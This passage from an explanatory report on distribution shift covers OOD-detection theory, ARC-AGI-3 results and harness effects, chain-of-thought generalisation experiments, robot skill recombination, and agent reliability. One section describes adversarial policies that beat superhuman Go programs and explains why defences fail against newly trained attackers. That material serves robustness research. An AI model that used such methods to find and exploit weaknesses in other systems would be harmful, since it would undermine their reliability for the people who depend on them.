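Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study a learner that trains only on familiar examples and must then pick out the inputs from another distribution when the two are mixed. They prove a no-free-lunch theorem for this task. If arbitrarily large sets of inputs could be divided between familiar and unfamiliar in any way, with any probabilities within each group, then no number of examples guarantees a small error in every case. This is because an input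 missing from the training data may be unfamiliar, or it may be a familiar kind that hasn't come up yet.

They distinguish between two kinds of success. In the weaker kind, the learner eventually reaches the desired accuracy, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution. In the stronger kind, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough.

| Assumption | Weaker success | Stronger success |
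|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | No | No |
| They are always more than a distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| They never overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | No, with two or more dimensions | No |
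| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a limited size |

Several of the positive results use a detector that accepts an input only if every possibility consistent with the training data makes that input familiar. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs are more than $\tau$ apart, the detector accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input. Its only mistakes are rejections of familiar inputs, which become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

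Filling that region can take a lot of data. If familiar inputs are spread evenly over a range of $10\tau$ in each of ten independent directions, it takes more than ten billion random examples for 95% of those inputs to lie within $\tau$ of an example. Garov and Chaudhuri note that detection works reasonably well in practice, and suggest that real data may have helpful properties of this kind. They also say that a suitably trained network's representations can separate the two groups, but a detector that uses these representations depends on what the network has learned to represent.

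At the ecologists' snowy site, a detector that measures distance by the whole picture might flag every photograph taken in snow, including coyotes that the classifier would have recognised. A detector that ignores the background would accept those coyotes, but it might also accept a lynx whose outline resembles a coyote's. Detection doesn't help when familiar-looking inputs have new correct labels, because the inputs themselves haven't changed. If the ecologists have a person label the flagged photographs, the early months at a new site could require a lot of manual work, but those labels would also supply the data that the classifier was missing.

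## Have the largest systems outgrown the problem?

Most of the experiments described so far used models trained on one dataset or a narrow set of examples. The largest systems of 2026 are trained on much of the public web and then on many further tasks, so fewer inputs are new to them. Ecologists with no photographs of coyotes in snow could use a model probably trained on thousands of them. Much of CLIP's robustness seems to come from this kind of variety in its training data, and users have no reason to object if that variety includes the inputs they need the model to handle.

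These systems can also reason at test time, using a chain of thought to try possible explanations and discard those that don't fit, so they may be able to work out a rule that never occurred in their training data. The best argument that large systems have outgrown distribution shift is that broad training leaves few unfamiliar cases and reasoning handles most of those.

### Games that no model has seen

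The most impressive evidence comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a test made up of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so facts from the web are of little direct use. The designers also tried to make every game different. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

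Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 are held out, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. The held-out games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so a developer who studies the public games learns the format but not much about the held-out ones.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the model needs. If a strong human player completes a level in $h$ actions and the model in $a$, the model scores

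$$\min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, and later levels count for more. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. The testers stop a model at about that point. A model that completed every level at the slowest permitted pace would therefore score about 4% overall.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April version of the paper. It must have failed most levels outright. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily complete them all.

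Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one setup and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The setups differ in their harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the earlier conversation when it gets too long.

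| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The models tested in March had a similarly minimal setup, so 62.7% is the better figure to compare with 0.50%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely quoted comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

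With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score. Astra may have struggled with the Standard harness mainly because it lost track of what it had already learned about a game. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calling the model a step change in solving new environments.

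As of early October 2026, these appear to be the latest verified results from a frontier model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a system with a self-reported score of 100% in July, but that score was on the public games. The foundation has shown that a program that replays recorded human moves can also score 100% on those games.

### What the games test

Astra's result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the player gets information from the new game after every move. The classifier in the coyote and lynx example would likewise need only one guess if it were told whether that guess was right. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests how quickly a model can learn from a new distribution, whereas a classifier at a new camera site has to be right without any feedback.

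Held-out games can also be of a familiar kind. The foundation believes this problem affected its two earlier tests, which used coloured-grid puzzles. A developer could have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The private puzzles would then be new, but the training data would include many like them. In one test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in a puzzle to the correct colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

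It is hard to know whether the same thing happened with Astra. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a set of programming problems in five obscure languages, notes that outside researchers can't see what the leading commercial models trained on. It therefore uses languages with at least 340 times fewer public code repositories than Python, so models are unlikely to have seen much of them.

Training on similar games would not make Astra's result trivial. The private games differ from the public ones, and specialised preparation has failed to carry over to other games before. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

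A bigger limitation is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing changes until the player acts. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is as general as a human.

### Reasoning about unfamiliar sequences

Researchers who train a model themselves know exactly what it has seen, so controlled experiments can separate reasoning from familiarity. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models to transform short strings of letters and write out the intermediate steps. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z, so "BEAR" becomes "ORNE". The other moves the first letter to the end, so "BEAR" becomes "EARB".

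Every task involved applying two operations in a row. The models were perfect on sequences they had trained on but did much worse on new ones.

| Sequences in training | Sequence in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move, move–replace, move–move | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move | Move–replace | 0% | 100% |
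| Move–replace | Replace–move | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the right answer is the original string, because replacing each letter twice moves it 26 places, back to where it started. The models wrote correct steps but gave the wrong answer almost every time. In the last two rows, they wrote the wrong steps but got every answer right, because the two operations give the same result in either order. Pruthi and colleagues found that this kind of equivalence can make small transformers look better at recombination than they are.

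After training on strings of four letters, the models also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or removing letters to get back to four. But when Zhao and colleagues continued the training with data in which only 15 in every 100,000 examples came from a new sequence that the models had failed on, they learned it quickly.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the apparent reasoning is a "mirage" that depends on similarity to the training data. They support this with a bound on the average loss in the test,

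$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss, $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. But this is only an upper limit. Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, the middle term alone equals $B$, so the bound allows any result from perfect accuracy to complete failure. For a sequence that never occurred in training, $\Delta$ is 1. The evidence for the mirage therefore has to come from the experiments.

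The models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, so their small size might explain the results. The researchers later fine-tuned two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same kind of task and found similar trends. This makes size a less convincing explanation, although both models are still much smaller than frontier models.

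The narrowness of the training seems a more serious objection. Two operations allow only four possible sequences, and training on three of them puts little pressure on a model to learn a general procedure. Uselis and colleagues' image networks also recombined factors poorly when each had only a few values. A frontier model has been trained on thousands of operations, usually with explanations in words. The experiments are good evidence that a model can produce correct-looking steps without having learned a procedure, but weaker evidence of how often frontier models face tasks this unfamiliar.

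### Tests of newer language models

Several studies from 2026 come closer to answering that question. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs questions about real documents with questions about fictitious ones that have the same structure and require the same reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 15.7% with the fictitious documents, whereas it would have stayed the same if the models had relied only on the document in front of them. The models rarely just repeated the real-world answer, so the study doesn't explain what went wrong. The drop is much smaller than the fall from 100% to 0.01% in the letter experiments.

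Prior knowledge may also limit which explanations a model considers. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), agents run experiments to work out physical laws. GPT-5.5 passed 64% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 45%. When GPT-5.5 failed, it was often because it had not considered the right kind of law, while Opus 4.7 had more trouble designing experiments, separating signal from noise and deciding when to stop. Of these problems, only the failure to consider the right kind of law points clearly to a dependence on familiar physics.

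Low scores alone are weaker evidence. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people were 96.1% accurate on visual tasks such as counting regions in an image, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6%. Without a matched set of familiar images, this gap doesn't show whether the models failed because the inputs were unusual or because they lacked the skill. The study also predates Astra.

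The same problem affects comparisons between fields of work. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored about 55% to 85% on computational mathematics and agriculture, but below 25% on education. The researchers think uneven training is part of the reason, because models get much more practice at tasks close to programming. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in difficulty.

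Frontier models seem to lose some accuracy when they can't rely on familiar facts, but they don't collapse the way narrowly trained models do.

### Robots and new combinations of skills

Robots are a harder case because there is no equivalent of the web for physical movements. Developers usually start with a large pretrained model that takes in images and instructions, then fine-tune it on demonstrations from a particular robot. In *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), Yang, Na and colleagues tested whether three such models could recombine skills learned from these demonstrations.

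In the simpler task, a simulated robot had to pick up a cube and place it on a plate, each in one of the same four colours. The demonstrations included every cube and every plate, but only in the four combinations where the colours matched, such as a blue cube on a blue plate. The other twelve combinations were missing. A second task added a button to press at the end, with two colours for each of the three objects. The table gives the range of success rates across the three models.

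| Task | Standard fine-tuning, demonstrated combinations | Standard fine-tuning, new combinations | Modified training, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 98.8–100% | 1.1–8.4% | 64.3–84.2% |
| Pick, place and press | 97.7–100% | 0.3–1.1% | 31.9–62.6% |

A robot that always picked up the right cube and then chose a plate at random would succeed about 25% of the time on the first task. The standard models did much worse, so they probably weren't just guessing. In one trial, a real robot was told to put the blue cube on the green plate but put it on the blue plate, as in the demonstrations.

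The demonstrations fit two rules equally well, "follow the instruction" and "put each cube on the plate of its own colour". The training set of red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts had the same problem. Pretraining on images and language could have led the models to the first rule, but after fine-tuning it usually hadn't. Freezing the pretrained vision and language part of the model, so that fine-tuning couldn't damage it, raised success on new pick-and-place combinations to 21.1% for one model and left the other two at 3.0% or less.

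The modified training combines augmentation with a change to the model's structure. Yang and colleagues take a scene from a demonstration and change its instruction, for example from "blue plate" to "green plate". No demonstration contains the right movement for this new pair, so they have the model represent the required skill separately from the scene. They then combine the skill representation from the changed instruction with a scene in which the robot was placing a cube on the green plate, and train the model to reproduce the movement recorded in that scene.

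On the real robot, this raised success on new combinations from 9 of 60 trials to 43 of 60, with the same demonstrations. Both versions succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on familiar combinations, so a test on those alone would have shown no difference.

The method needs demonstrations of every individual skill and a fixed order of operations. It also assumes that the target of a later step doesn't affect the current one. That is reasonable for cubes, but a person might hold a jug differently depending on whether they will pour from it or put it on a shelf next.

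### A superhuman program with a determined opponent

In the robot experiments, the researchers chose the missing combinations before testing the models. An opponent can instead study a finished system and look for whatever makes it fail. The board game Go is a good test of this because its best programs are far stronger than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that a program trained only to exploit KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of it. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by leading it into a type of position that KataGo badly misjudged. A member of the research team learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

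*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences, which roughly match the three routes in this report's earlier sections. KataGo's developer had added hand-written examples of the difficult positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues tried nine rounds of adversarial training, in which the program learned to beat an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved program. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture.

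All three defended programs lost to newly trained adversaries. The table shows how often they lost and how many search steps they used per move. More steps generally make a program play better.

| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions (version of December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions (version of December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
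| Added positions (version of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks used in training. After KataGo's developer added the positions, it never lost to the original adversary. In the nine-round experiment, the program soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained against, given enough search. The new adversaries mostly won with variations of the same attack. Human players found these variations no harder to defend against than the original, but what the programs learned about one didn't carry over smoothly to the next.

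The transformer result suggests that convolution isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think the more likely cause is that these programs learn mainly by playing against themselves. A program and its copy have the same habits, so they rarely create the positions that both misjudge, and billions of moves can leave part of the game unexplored. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or a different architecture, would solve the problem.

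KataGo's developer responded again in February 2024 by adding positions from two of the new attacks. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games. These figures are for programs from that period, and later versions may be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

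### Average performance and reliability

The results from ARC-AGI-3 and Go are compatible because they measure different things. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 made their games without knowing where Astra would fail, so Astra's score estimates its average performance on games of that kind. The Go adversaries trained against a fixed opponent until they found a way to beat it, so their result is closer to the worst-case risk that Arjovsky uses.

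Average scores can rise quickly while reliability improves more slowly, even without an opponent. *Claw-Eval* (2026) had AI agents try each of a set of everyday tasks three times.

| Model | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% | 10.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% | 16.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% | 15.6 points |
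| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% | 21.4 points |

The newer models are better both at solving a task at least once and at solving it every time, but the first ability has improved faster. On about a fifth of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. When models failed a task on all three attempts, the most common cause was acting on an assumption without reading the information supplied, and reasoning at test time can't help an agent adapt to new information it never reads.

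A change in circumstances can also make a rare failure common without anyone looking for it. Suppose a self-driving car makes a mistake at one in 100,000 ordinary junctions, but at one in 20 junctions where the traffic lights have failed. If the lights are out at one junction in 10,000, the car makes about 1.5 mistakes per 100,000 junctions. During a power cut that affects half the junctions in a city, it would make about 2,500. The car's long-term average would barely show the problem. Every other car with the same software would start making these mistakes on the same day.

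An adversary can deliberately search for rare failures. If a system fails in one situation in 10,000, someone who can test it freely would need about 10,000 random attempts to find a failure, and could then use it repeatedly. Reducing the failure rate to one in a million would make random search take 100 times longer, but an adversary that learns from its attempts can find failures much faster. After the Go program had gone through nine rounds of defensive training, a new adversary learned to beat it in more than 60% of games at 256 search steps per move. Training this adversary took about 500 days of computation on a single graphics processor, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the undefended program.
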